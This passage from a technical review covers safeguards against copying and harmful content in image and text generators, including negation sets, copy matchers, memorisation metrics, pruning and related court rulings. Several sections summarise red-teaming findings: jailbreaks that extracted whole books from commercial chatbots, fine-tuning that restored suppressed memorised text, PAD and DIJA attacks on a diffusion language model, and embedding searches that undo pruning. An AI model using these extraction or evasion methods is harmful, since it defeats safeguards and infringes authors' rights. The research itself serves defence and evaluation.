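The list of images helped in every row. It helped SLD most on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which are written to produce nudity without naming it and so contain few words that a keyword-based method can use. Without any keywords, Safe Denoiser reduced the failure rate on these prompts to 0.633, close to what SAFREE achieved alone. The best combination with SAFREE still failed on more than two prompts in five. SLD with Safety-Guided Flow failed less often but made image quality considerably worse. The Ring-A-Bell column is based on few pictures, so 0.127 and 0.051 correspond to only about ten and four failures.

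The test favoured the list because the 515 reference images on it were themselves failures of the model being tested. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated them, and NudeNet had selected them, the same classifier later used, with the same 0.6 threshold, to identify failures. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, which produced less nudity to begin with, Safe Denoiser lowered the failure rate on the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 0.304 to 0.203.

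Kim and colleagues also varied when Safety-Guided Flow pushes. Pushing only during the first 20% or 40% of the denoising produced fewer nude pictures than pushing longer or later, even when they held the total push constant. In the copying tests, however, pushing throughout the denoising reduced similarity slightly more than pushing only early, and Yusuf and colleagues got less overlap by continuing for three-quarters of the process than by stopping halfway. A likely reason is that the broad composition largely determines whether a picture shows a nude body, whereas a near-copy also depends on details that form later, so a single schedule may not suit both harms.

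A wider test used CoPro, a set of prompts in seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. Kim and colleagues put 3,000 unsafe images from all seven categories into one negation set and ran 10,000 prompts. The Q16 classifier estimated the probability that each picture was inappropriate. Safe Denoiser alone reduced the average probability from 0.223 to 0.187 and lowered it in every category, though about two-thirds of the reduction came from self-harm and harassment.

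The results were more mixed when Safe Denoiser was combined with a keyword-based method. With SAFREE, the average score improved from 0.153 to 0.144, but the score for illegal activity worsened from 0.144 to 0.161 and the score for shocking content from 0.150 to 0.159. With SLD, the average improved from 0.170 to 0.151, but the scores for hate and shocking content each worsened by 0.007. Kim and colleagues give no error bars because they lacked the computing power, so the smaller changes may be noise.

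For text, Yusuf and colleagues prompted MDLM with the openings of toxic passages and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to classify the continuations. The share classified as unsafe fell from 38.4% to 32.6% when the negation set came from the same collection as the prompts, and to 32.8% and 33.4% with negation sets from two other collections. On LLaDA, a larger model, the negation set from the same collection as the prompts reduced the share from 19.8% to 14.8%, but one of the other two sets reduced it only to 17.6%.

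Adding references helped only up to a point. In a separate run, MDLM's unsafe share was 34.8% with 100 references, 31.2% with 1,000 and 32.8% with 5,000. Yusuf and colleagues attribute the rise at 5,000 to dilution, in which extra references take weight away from the few that matter. An operator blocking toxic text can therefore stop at about a thousand examples, but someone protecting a catalogue of photographs has to list every one, because any photograph left off the list is unprotected.

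Given a list of 1,000 harmful responses, the same method cut the success rate of PAD attacks on LLaDA-1.5, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, from 43.6% to 29.0%. PAD attacks plant gaps in the attacker's text for the model to fill. The success rate of a similar attack, DIJA, barely changed, going from 64.3% to 62.8%. As a side effect, the model refused only 6.0% of ordinary jailbreak prompts, down from 83.0%. The measured attack success rate on those prompts also fell, from 5.2% to 3.2%, which suggests that most of the lost refusals became harmless answers. However, Llama Guard flagged more of the outputs in several of these tests, and Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that only human reviewers could rule out a real loss of safety.

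Safe Denoiser and SPELL did far more damage to harmless outputs in a test on a single class of image. Kim and colleagues took a model that draws any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes on request and gave it photographs of Chihuahuas to avoid. Without either method, a classifier recognised 68% of the requested Chihuahuas, and with either one it recognised none. But across the other 999 classes, the share of images recognised as the requested class fell from 76% to 14% with Safe Denoiser and to 1% with SPELL. The paper reports these figures only in an appendix. SPELL ran with a radius of 300 in this test, and a smaller one might have spared more of the other classes, though perhaps it would have let some Chihuahuas through.

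### When one safety direction works against another

The setbacks in individual CoPro categories may mean that pushing away from several harms at once works less well than pushing away from one. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5, keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the categories of unsafe keywords. The table shows the percentage of pictures that were harmful.

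| Keywords used | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

On sexual prompts, using only the keywords for sexual content nearly eliminated harmful pictures, while using the full set of categories left almost half the pictures harmful. Using only the keywords for hate produced slightly more harmful pictures than using no safeguard. Xiang and colleagues call this harmful conflict and distinguish two mechanisms: pushing a picture away from one kind of content can move it towards another, and the directions of these pushes partly cancel when the program combines them.

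The amount of cancelling depends on the angle between the pushes. If two pushes of equal strength form an angle θ, their average keeps a fraction (1 + cos θ)/2 of each, which is a half at a right angle and zero for opposite directions. Averaging seven such pushes, all at right angles to one another, would leave a seventh of each. SLD joins all the keywords into one text, from which the network produces a single direction, so it doesn't literally average. But when Xiang and colleagues broke that combined direction down into its categories, they found the part directed against sexual content had lost much of its strength.

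On the violence prompts, every set of keywords reduced the harm, including those for sexual content, and the full set came fairly close to the keywords for violence alone. So combining categories doesn't always fail badly, but an operator can't know in advance which pairs will conflict. Xiang and colleagues also found that the directions shift relative to one another during denoising, and that SAFREE has similar conflicts.

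The proposed fix, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), compares the direction in which the prompt is taking the picture with the direction of each harmful category at every step, then pushes away from only the closest match. It needs no training and can be added to SLD or SAFREE. Across four sets of test prompts, it reduced the rate of harmful pictures by up to 15.4% compared with existing methods. With SLD, it presumably needs a separate prediction for every category at each step, which would slow generation.

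CASG improves safety by sorting harms into categories and identifying which one applies, which makes it less harm-agnostic. The conflict study used keywords, so its figures don't apply directly to lists of images. With a narrow bandwidth, Safe Denoiser's weighting can select a kind of harm without naming it, which may be why the method, used alone, improved results in all seven CoPro categories.

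### People

The only numerical test of a negation set on people targeted a group, women. Kim and colleagues used a model that generates random faces, 64.0% of which a classifier labelled female. They gave Safe Denoiser 1,000 photographs of women to avoid, and the female share fell to 55.6%. SPELL reduced it further, to 53.1%, but worsened the FID from 109.07 to 130.52, while Safe Denoiser improved it to 96.57. The test was meant to correct an imbalance between the sexes, and a modest shift may be welcome for that purpose. The same shift would be very weak as a safeguard, since more than half the faces were still labelled female.

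The test is also a poor measure of how well the method protects one particular woman. Her face would make up a tiny part of what the model can draw, so the female share could stay at 64.0% whether or not the method worked for her. Researchers would have to check whether she was still recognisable in the outputs and whether the method had also removed women who resemble her.

Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the method on an individual when they used the memorised photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. With images of her from the internet as the negation set, Safe Denoiser produced a new picture with similar hair colour or clothing instead of the copy. This single, unscored example shows that the method avoided a photograph, but not whether a viewer would still think the new picture showed Lotz. They describe privacy-sensitive generation as an ongoing challenge, partly because the field has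 no standard measures for it.

Jin and colleagues tested their pruning method, UniForget, on 700 prompts for celebrities. They asked two vision-language models, GPT-4o and LLaVA, whether each picture contained the protected content. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which each one detected it, for the image generator FLUX schnell and its pruned versions. The FID is calculated on pictures generated from ordinary captions.

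| Version | GPT-4o | LLaVA | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.2 | 52.6 | 32.0 |
| Weak pruning | 32.1 | 36.7 | 32.1 |
| Medium pruning | 17.4 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Strong pruning | 5.3 | 23.3 | 38.9 |
| Strong pruning, then retraining | 7.4 | 25.6 | 31.5 |

Strong pruning switched off 16.3% of the components and removed most of the celebrities by GPT-4o's count, but fewer than three in five by LLaVA's. It also reduced the CLIP score from 0.29 to 0.25. A short round of retraining restored both quality scores and brought back only a few of the celebrities. At milder settings, the loss of quality depends on the captions. Medium pruning barely changed the FID in the table, but raised it from 42.1 to 50.9 on captions from LAION, the source of the neutral training prompts.

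Without modification, UniForget worked on fictional characters as well as famous faces, but not on a broad category such as nudity. With strong pruning, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 68.7% to 16.3% for anime and from 42.6% to 9.1% for comics. Pruning did not remove nudity because the method treats it as neutral content, so Jin and colleagues paired UniForget with Concept Ablation, a concept-erasure method. On one set of prompts, Concept Ablation alone reduced nudity from 30.3% to 17.4%, and adding strong pruning left it at 19.3%.

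Even for people, the result covers only those the model has already memorised. Jin and colleagues say that UniForget can't guarantee the removal of any particular concept, so the pruned model may still produce images of a celebrity who has complained. The method doesn't protect the schoolteacher if someone uploads a photograph of her to the generator.

*SuMa* (2025), a paper on concept erasure, reports that erasure methods which work well on broad unsafe content fail on narrow targets such as copyrighted characters and celebrities. Narrow targets closely resemble things the model should still be able to generate. Losing some swimwear when erasing nudity is tolerable, but erasing one actor must leave every similar-looking person intact.

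### Missing comparisons

None of these studies tests one method on copies, categories and individual people with the same model and equal tuning effort. Safe Denoiser comes nearest, but its tests used different models for nudity, Chihuahuas and faces, and the settings also varied. The strength η ranged from 0.02 for Chihuahuas to 0.69 for the Lotz photograph. The push covered the early steps for nudity, the middle of the process for Chihuahuas and every step for faces. In the text experiments with MDLM, the strength was 1 against toxic passages and up to 128 against copied ones. Even if these choices are all sensible, a difference between two results can come from the harm, the model or the tuning.

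One experiment shows how much tuning can matter. Kim and colleagues compared SPELL with the newer Safety-Guided Flow on Stable Diffusion 3, using both to avoid reproducing training images while generating 500 ImageNet classes. With the strength set to 1.0 and an early stop, SPELL's FID (lower is better) was 48.50 and Safety-Guided Flow's was 31.81. With the strength at 0.03, the figures were 32.77 and 31.95, and the variety of the images was also almost the same.

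Researchers have also not tested a negation set that mixes protected photographs, gory scenes and pictures of one person. An operator would need such a set to replace three mechanisms with one, and the conflict study gives some reason to expect trouble. Only the tests on harmful categories included attacks, in the form of nudity and jailbreak prompts that people had designed to defeat safeguards. The copying tests used ordinary class names or the openings of training passages, and no user tried to get round the pruning in the celebrity test.

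## Detecting and preventing copies of specific works

The item test needs a matcher, a program that scores how close an output is to each work on a list. Matchers differ mainly in how much a copy can change before they miss it.

### Matching images

An exact hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file's bytes into a string of 256 bits, and two files match only if every bit of their hashes agrees. This method needs no threshold and practically never produces false matches. But altering one pixel gives a completely different hash, and saving a picture in another format alters many pixels. Nasr and colleagues found that converting a PNG file to a medium-quality JPEG changes the image by an average pixel distance of 0.02, about two-thirds of the distance between the Lotz photograph and its generated copy. Exact hashes can find identical files in a training set or catch a known file when someone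 uploads it again, but they are almost useless for checking a generator's output.

Perceptual hashes give similar pictures similar strings of bits. PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, shrinks a greyscale version of the picture to 64 by 64 pixels, measures 256 coarse patterns of light and dark, and records whether each is stronger or weaker than the median. Software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, and Meta suggests treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. Compression and resizing flip only a few bits, but mirroring, rotation and heavy cropping flip many because they move the patterns. An operator can store extra hashes for mirrored and rotated versions, but not for every crop.

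SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) is a neural network that produces embeddings for detecting copied images. Its developers trained it to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture and different embeddings to different pictures. The similarity score for two pictures is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Researchers commonly treat a score of 0.7 or more as a near-exact copy and 0.5 or more as a partial one, such as a picture that repeats the layout of a training image but changes some details.

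In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked these thresholds on 1,500 generated pictures that they had labelled by hand. SSCD was 99.5% accurate at distinguishing near-exact copies from unrelated pictures, but only 66.1% accurate for partial copies. The problem seems to be the threshold rather than the embedding, because a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pictures would have caught 99.3% of the partial copies. They also found that SSCD can miss a nearly identical picture if a small region differs.

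They prefer MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. MS-SSIM took 24 seconds to compare one picture with 500 others, while SSCD took over five minutes. This gap may matter little in a working filter, however, because an operator could compute the SSCD embeddings of the protected works once and store them. MS-SSIM also compares pictures position by position, which presumably makes it weak at detecting mirrored or cropped copies.

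A fixed threshold can also produce false matches. Nasr and colleagues searched for copies among the outputs of small models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. A generated blue sky was 0.06 away from its nearest training image, closer than a copied car at 0.07. But the sky was equally close to many other skies, while almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away from the car. The researchers therefore divided each distance by half the average distance to the 50 nearest training images. With this relative score, they found 1,280 copied images, about 2.5% of the training set.

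### Signs of memorization during generation

Some copying can be detected without access to the protected work, because memorization changes how a generator responds to a prompt. A generator usually produces different pictures from the same prompt when the starting noise changes, but if it has memorized a picture for that prompt, it produces nearly the same one every time. Carlini and colleagues used this difference to search Stable Diffusion for copies in 2023. They generated 500 pictures for each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all, and looked for groups of at least ten near-identical results. They then compared these results with the training set and confirmed 94 copies within a pixel distance of 0.15. Checking by eye raised the total to 109.

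Generating hundreds of pictures per prompt is far too slow for a filter. Yuxin Wen and colleagues proposed a faster test in 2024, using two predictions that most image generators already make at each step, one with the prompt c and one without it. The score is the size of the difference between them,

‖ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)‖,

where ε is the predicted noise. With an ordinary prompt, the words adjust a picture that the starting noise has partly determined. With a memorised prompt, the words determine nearly everything, so the difference is unusually large from the first steps. The developer sets the threshold using ordinary prompts. When a score exceeds it, the program can stop, or it can alter the prompt's embedding until the score falls.

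This test is useful when nobody knows what a model has memorised. But it does not identify the copied work, so it would block a licensed photograph as readily as an unlicensed one. It may also miss a prompt that fixes only a small part of the image, since the score covers the whole of it.

### Matching text

The simplest text matcher finds the longest run of words that an output shares with a reference text. Researchers have commonly required an exact match of 50 tokens (the short pieces in which language models produce text), or about 38 words. A single wrong word can cause this test to miss a copied passage. If a model reproduces a 75-word passage but gets the 38th word wrong, the longest matching run is 37 words, which is too short for the test to detect.

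*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rejoins such broken runs. It finds the shared runs, joins neighbours at most two words apart, and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins pieces up to ten words apart and keeps only blocks of at least 100 matching words. The score, near-verbatim recall, is the number of matching words in these blocks divided by the length of the book. A paraphrase scores zero, and so does an isolated 90-word passage copied exactly, because the researchers preferred missing some copies to counting coincidences.

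These scores depend on what the model happened to write. Extraction probability measures the model itself. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, take 100 tokens z₁ to z₁₀₀ from a book, give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the other 50:

p_z = Pr(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × Pr(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × Pr(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉).

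The calculation takes one pass through the model, but it requires token probabilities, which companies rarely reveal for their commercial models. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, their product, p_z, would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if p_z is at least 0.1%, or one success in about 1,000 attempts. To check this threshold, they tested models on books published after the models were trained. In one novel, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³% except the copyright notice and popular quotations. The threshold therefore produces very few false matches and probably misses some memorisation.

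A test for exact copies misses continuations that differ from the original by a word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total probability of all continuations within a few edits of the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact text, but at least a 35.8% probability of producing either that text or one of two slightly different versions. Checking every version is infeasible, because changing up to two tokens out of 50 gives more than a trillion possibilities. The method therefore follows only the likeliest continuations, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. On Wikipedia text, it raised the share of sequences that count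 as extractable from the model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

### Whole books from language models

A low average rate can hide heavy memorisation of individual books. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues sampled sequences from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The model had memorised about 0.6% of these sequences. Because courts generally judge infringement one work at a time, the researchers also moved their 100-token window through each of 200 books, in steps of ten characters, and repeated the test on 14 models. Most models had memorised little of most books, but some had memorised far more of certain books. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued Meta. It shows the percentage of each book that lies in passages with at least the given extraction probability.

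| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

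All three models had Books3 in their training data, so a book's presence there does not determine how much of it a model memorises. Reproducing a book in 50-token pieces requires prompting the model with the real text before each piece, unlike generating the book in one go. Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a whole Harry Potter book in one go, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D". The output matched the original almost word for word, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1, though their program had to supply the chapter headings.

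Commercial systems add refusals and filters. Ahmed and colleagues tested four such systems in August and September 2025. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of a Harry Potter book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced only 4.0% because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. The four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the settings differed between them, so the figures cannot be used to rank the companies or judge their current products. They do show that users could extract entire books from widely used products despite the safeguards.

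Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found a similar weakness without giving the models any text from the books they tested. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then supplied summaries of other books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect, but machine-written stories had little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning led the models to reproduce text they had already memorised during their original training.

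The coverage figures count any shared run of five or more words and combine 100 attempts per excerpt, so they need careful interpretation. In the tests on unrelated authors, more than three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. For some books, though, the long runs alone are evidence of copying. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published both before and after training it to behave as an assistant. The earlier version readily reproduced books and the later one hardly did. Fine-tuning the later version on Murakami's writing brought most of the text back, because the assistant training had suppressed the memorised text without removing it.

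### Preventing copies in training and decoding

Repetition is the best-known cause of memorization. Nasr and colleagues extracted images from Stable Diffusion most often when the training set held at least 100 near-duplicates of them, but they searched mainly among duplicated images, so they had little chance of finding others. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often.

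Deduplication misses any duplicates that the developer's matcher fails to detect, and it cannot prevent all copying. Nasr and colleagues tested Imagen on the 500 most unusual training images, and it reproduced three, all of them unique in the training set. Well-known books are harder to protect because deleting extra copies of a file leaves the passages repeated in reviews, fan sites and quotation pages.

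A developer can also change what the model learns from each example. Some methods skip training images that already show signs of memorization. For text, the "goldfish loss" that Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024 leaves a fixed selection of tokens, such as one in four, out of the training error, so the model has to predict those tokens without having been trained on them in that passage. A 50-token passage contains about 12 of them. If the model predicts each correctly half the time, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is about 1 in 4,000. That is below the 0.1% threshold for memorization, but the model would still be likely to produce a version with several wrong words.

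Filters can also act while the model writes. In 2022, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues tested one that keeps a compact index of every run of a set length, such as ten tokens, in the protected text. When the next token would complete one of these runs, the filter picks a different token. This keeps exact copies of that length out of the output, but the model can substitute a synonym or change the capitals and continue with the memorised text. The researchers say in their paper's title that preventing verbatim memorization gives "a false sense of privacy".

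Such a filter also blocks passages from other works, because books quote them. In the 2025 tests by Cooper and colleagues, a model that had not been trained on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* could still complete four parts of it, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A filter built from the book's full text would block these quotations wherever they appeared.

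### Near access-freeness

Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed a mathematical guarantee against copying in 2023. They compare the model p with a "safe" model that had no access to the protected work C. In the strictest version, p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, protected work C and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x).

If the safe model would write a certain page with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and k is 10, p writes it with a probability of at most about 10⁻²⁷. The definition follows the principle in copyright law that nobody can copy a work without having had access to it.

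To build such a model, the developer splits the training works into two halves and trains one model on each. The combined model gives every output the smaller of the two probabilities and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z.

Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If a work occurs in only one half, the model trained on the other half is the safe model, and p is at most 1/Z times the safe model's probability for the same output. If Z is 0.5, that factor is 2 and k is 1. A passage that only one of the two models has memorised therefore becomes very unlikely. This again depends on deduplication, because both models may memorise a work that occurs in both halves.

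The definition covers one answer at a time, so it can miss copying spread over many answers. Suppose a model has memorised a book as a string of zeros and ones, and a user asks for digit number n. The safe model can only guess, so it gives the right digit with probability 0.5. The model that memorised the book gives it with probability 1, which the definition allows when k is 1. A user who asks for every digit obtains the whole book, even though the model satisfies the definition on each prompt. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), Aloni Cohen proved that near access-free models can permit verbatim copying.

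Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues have raised the opposite objection, that the definition can be too strict. Copyright does not protect facts or ideas and permits some quotation, so a model may draw heavily on a particular book without infringing its copyright.

### Pruning can hide an image without removing it

UniForget and several other pruning methods assume that a small group of parameters holds the memorised content. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two such methods, NeMo and Wanda. Both run memorised captions through the model, identify the neurons or weights most involved in the copying, and switch them off.

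Kowalczuk and colleagues then looked for other inputs that would bring the images back. They adjusted the numbers in the caption's embedding, y, while leaving the pruned weights alone. Each of 50 steps made the model better at denoising the memorised image x:

y ← y − η·∇_y ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖².

Here x_t is the memorised image with noise ε added, t is the noise level, ε_θ is the model's prediction of the noise, and η is the step size. The table gives the SSCD similarity between the generated pictures and the training image, with 0.7 as the threshold for a copy.

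| Model | Original caption | Adjusted embedding | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, memorised images | 0.90 | not applicable | 14.44 |
| Unmodified, other training images | 0.17 | 0.48 | 14.44 |
| NeMo | 0.33 | 0.91 | 15.16 |
| Wanda | 0.20 | 0.76 | 16.86 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.15 | 0.36 | 13.61 |

Pruning stopped the copies when the model received the original captions, but the adjusted embeddings brought them back. The second row is a control for the possibility that enough adjustment could force any picture out of any model. The search reached only 0.48 for images that the model had not memorised.

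For a single memorised image, Kowalczuk and colleagues started the search from 100 random points, and every search found an embedding that produced a copy. These embeddings were further apart than the starting points and not all close to the original caption, so blocking a region around the caption would not help. The model's internal activity varied about as much across these 100 embeddings as it did across 100 different memorised images. In most layers, the weights Wanda selected for two embeddings of the same image overlapped by less than 60%.

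Heavier pruning with Wanda could erase an image, but only by removing about 10% of the weights in the targeted layers, and the model could then no longer reliably draw related things. Kowalczuk and colleagues do not claim to have disproved that memorization is local, since there may be a small set of responsible weights that current methods have not found.

The search requires the memorised image and access to the model's internals, so it reveals little about how often an ordinary user would get a copy. Someone who already has the image also gains nothing by extracting it. However, the search provides strong evidence that the pruned weights still contain the image.

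The proposed remedy, adversarial fine-tuning, uses the same search to train the model. The developer first generates 25 substitute pictures for each memorised caption with NeMo switched on, so that they fit the caption without copying the original. In each round, the program finds a new embedding that triggers the copy and trains the model to produce a substitute instead. It mixes in an equal number of ordinary captioned pictures to preserve the model's general ability. After five passes, the search could no longer recover the memorised images, and the FID had improved slightly.

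The score of 0.36 after this treatment is lower than the 0.48 for images that the model had never memorised. The fine-tuning may therefore have made the model harder to search in this way, as well as removing the images, so a different attack might give a different result. The method also requires a list of the memorised images.

Another problem with such tests, according to Di and colleagues, is that a similarity score treats all parts of a picture alike, although copying a common background pattern does much less harm than copying a protected object. Their measure, FB-Mem, separates the foreground from the background in both pictures, then checks for a copy of the whole image, then of the foreground, and then of the background. They give a safeguard 2 points for turning a full copy into an unrelated picture, 1.5 for leaving only a copied background, and 0.5 for leaving a copied foreground.

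By this measure, most of the methods they tested, including NeMo and Wanda, removed more than 90% of full copies, but many copied foregrounds remained. Di and colleagues also found that images generated from one prompt could match up to 17 different training images, so they grouped related captions and switched off all the neurons that NeMo had identified for any caption in the group. This raised the average score from 0.74 to 0.83 but somewhat reduced image quality.

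Weighting copies by their content is sensible, but foreground and background are a rough guide to what matters. In a landscape photograph, the program may treat the protected part as background. The researchers also set the point values by their own judgement, and a court might not agree that a copied foreground deserves half a point as an improvement.

### When the weights themselves may be a copy

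An output filter does not remove memorised text from a model's weights. If the law treats weights that contain a memorised book as a copy of that book, a developer who blocks every infringing output may still be liable for making or distributing the model. In their 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues argue that some models could count as copies or derivative works under US law. Fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, might still protect them, but this defence may be harder to make when a company gives the weights to others. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and Cooper and colleagues think this could threaten companies' existence if open models turn out to contain very many books.

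US courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that models are derivative works. In two 2025 rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges held that training a language model can be fair use, with limitations. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of plaintiffs had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Liu and colleagues argue that their results undermine one premise of such rulings, that the companies' safeguards prevent reproduction.

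The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court concluded from these outputs that the models' weights contained the lyrics. It held that this storage was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights consist only of numbers, because a user could make the lyrics visible with a prompt. OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception permits copying for automated analysis, not the lasting storage of whole lyrics in a model. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the outputs.

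A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled differently in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article" under the relevant statute. But she held that a model which does not store or reproduce the works, and never has, is not an infringing copy. Getty had already dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned, but the block did not resolve the dispute about the weights.

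The two rulings rest on different findings about what the models contained, so they conflict less than they seem to. GEMA had outputs that matched its songs, whereas Getty did not base its case on stored copies of its photographs. The near-copies that Nasr and colleagues extracted would make it hard to defend the premise that Stable Diffusion stores none of the images it was trained on. A claimant with such evidence might do better in London than Getty did. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

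The Munich court ruled largely for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. GEMA had argued that Suno's models memorised large parts of existing songs. *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* (The Munich Eye) reports that the court barred outputs that closely imitate six songs. *KI-Urteil* (laut.de, 2026) adds that Suno may not use the songs for training without permission and must disclose related profits. Suno denies copying the songs directly. Neither Munich ruling was final at that time, and OpenAI's appeal was still pending.

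The EU's highest court may partly settle whether AI developers are liable for outputs that infringe copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. Such opinions do not bind the court.

If the Munich view prevails, deduplication, selective training and adversarial fine-tuning will matter more than filters, because they change what the weights contain. A developer would still struggle to prove that a model no longer contains a work. An extraction test can show that a text is present, but a failed test may mean only that the tester used the wrong prompt, as with GPT-4o before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it.

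## Detecting and preventing whole categories of content

A safeguard against a category such as gore needs a detector that generalises, because no finite list can cover the category. If gory pictures differed in only five respects, say the injury, the victim, the setting, the camera angle and the style, with 20 options for each, there would be 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations, and a user could always think of another. A copy matcher loaded with a million of these pictures would recognise near-copies of them and miss the rest.

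### From a written policy to a decision

A category detector usually starts from a written policy. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, uses a policy that covers ten areas of risk. Its rule on violence prohibits content "encouraging or facilitating physical harm or dangerous acts, or depicting graphic violence". A detector can look for graphic violence in the picture itself, but whether a picture encourages violence depends partly on who sees it and why.

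Developers turn policies into detectors in two main ways. In the older approach, people label thousands of images as safe or unsafe, and a program fits a classifier to the labels. Many of these classifiers are small. They take an image's CLIP embedding v(x) and compute a score such as

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·v(x) + b))).

Training sets the weights w and the offset b so that the score is near 1 for images labelled unsafe and near 0 for the rest. The policy affects the classifier only through these labels, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

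In the newer approach, the developer gives the policy to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. *FVH-Bench* tested two specialised moderators, ShieldGemma 2 and Shieldstral, and two general models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL, with the same policy. The general models had to return a verdict and a brief explanation. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a moderator trained to change its verdict with the policy, so that it allows sexual images where the operator permits them but still blocks other prohibited content. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) replaces the safe/unsafe choice with five labels and a harm category, which could let an operator send borderline images to a human reviewer.

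A policy written in words is easy to change, but a detector's accuracy also depends on the wording of the instruction. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 images in 11 categories. It tested the model using F1, which combines the share of harmful images caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when the prompt simply asked whether an image was safe, 0.68 when the prompt added definitions of the categories, and 0.71 when it also told the model to forget its own idea of what is unsafe.

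### Disagreement and context

People who label images often disagree. Researchers measure this with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − P_c) / (1 − P_c),

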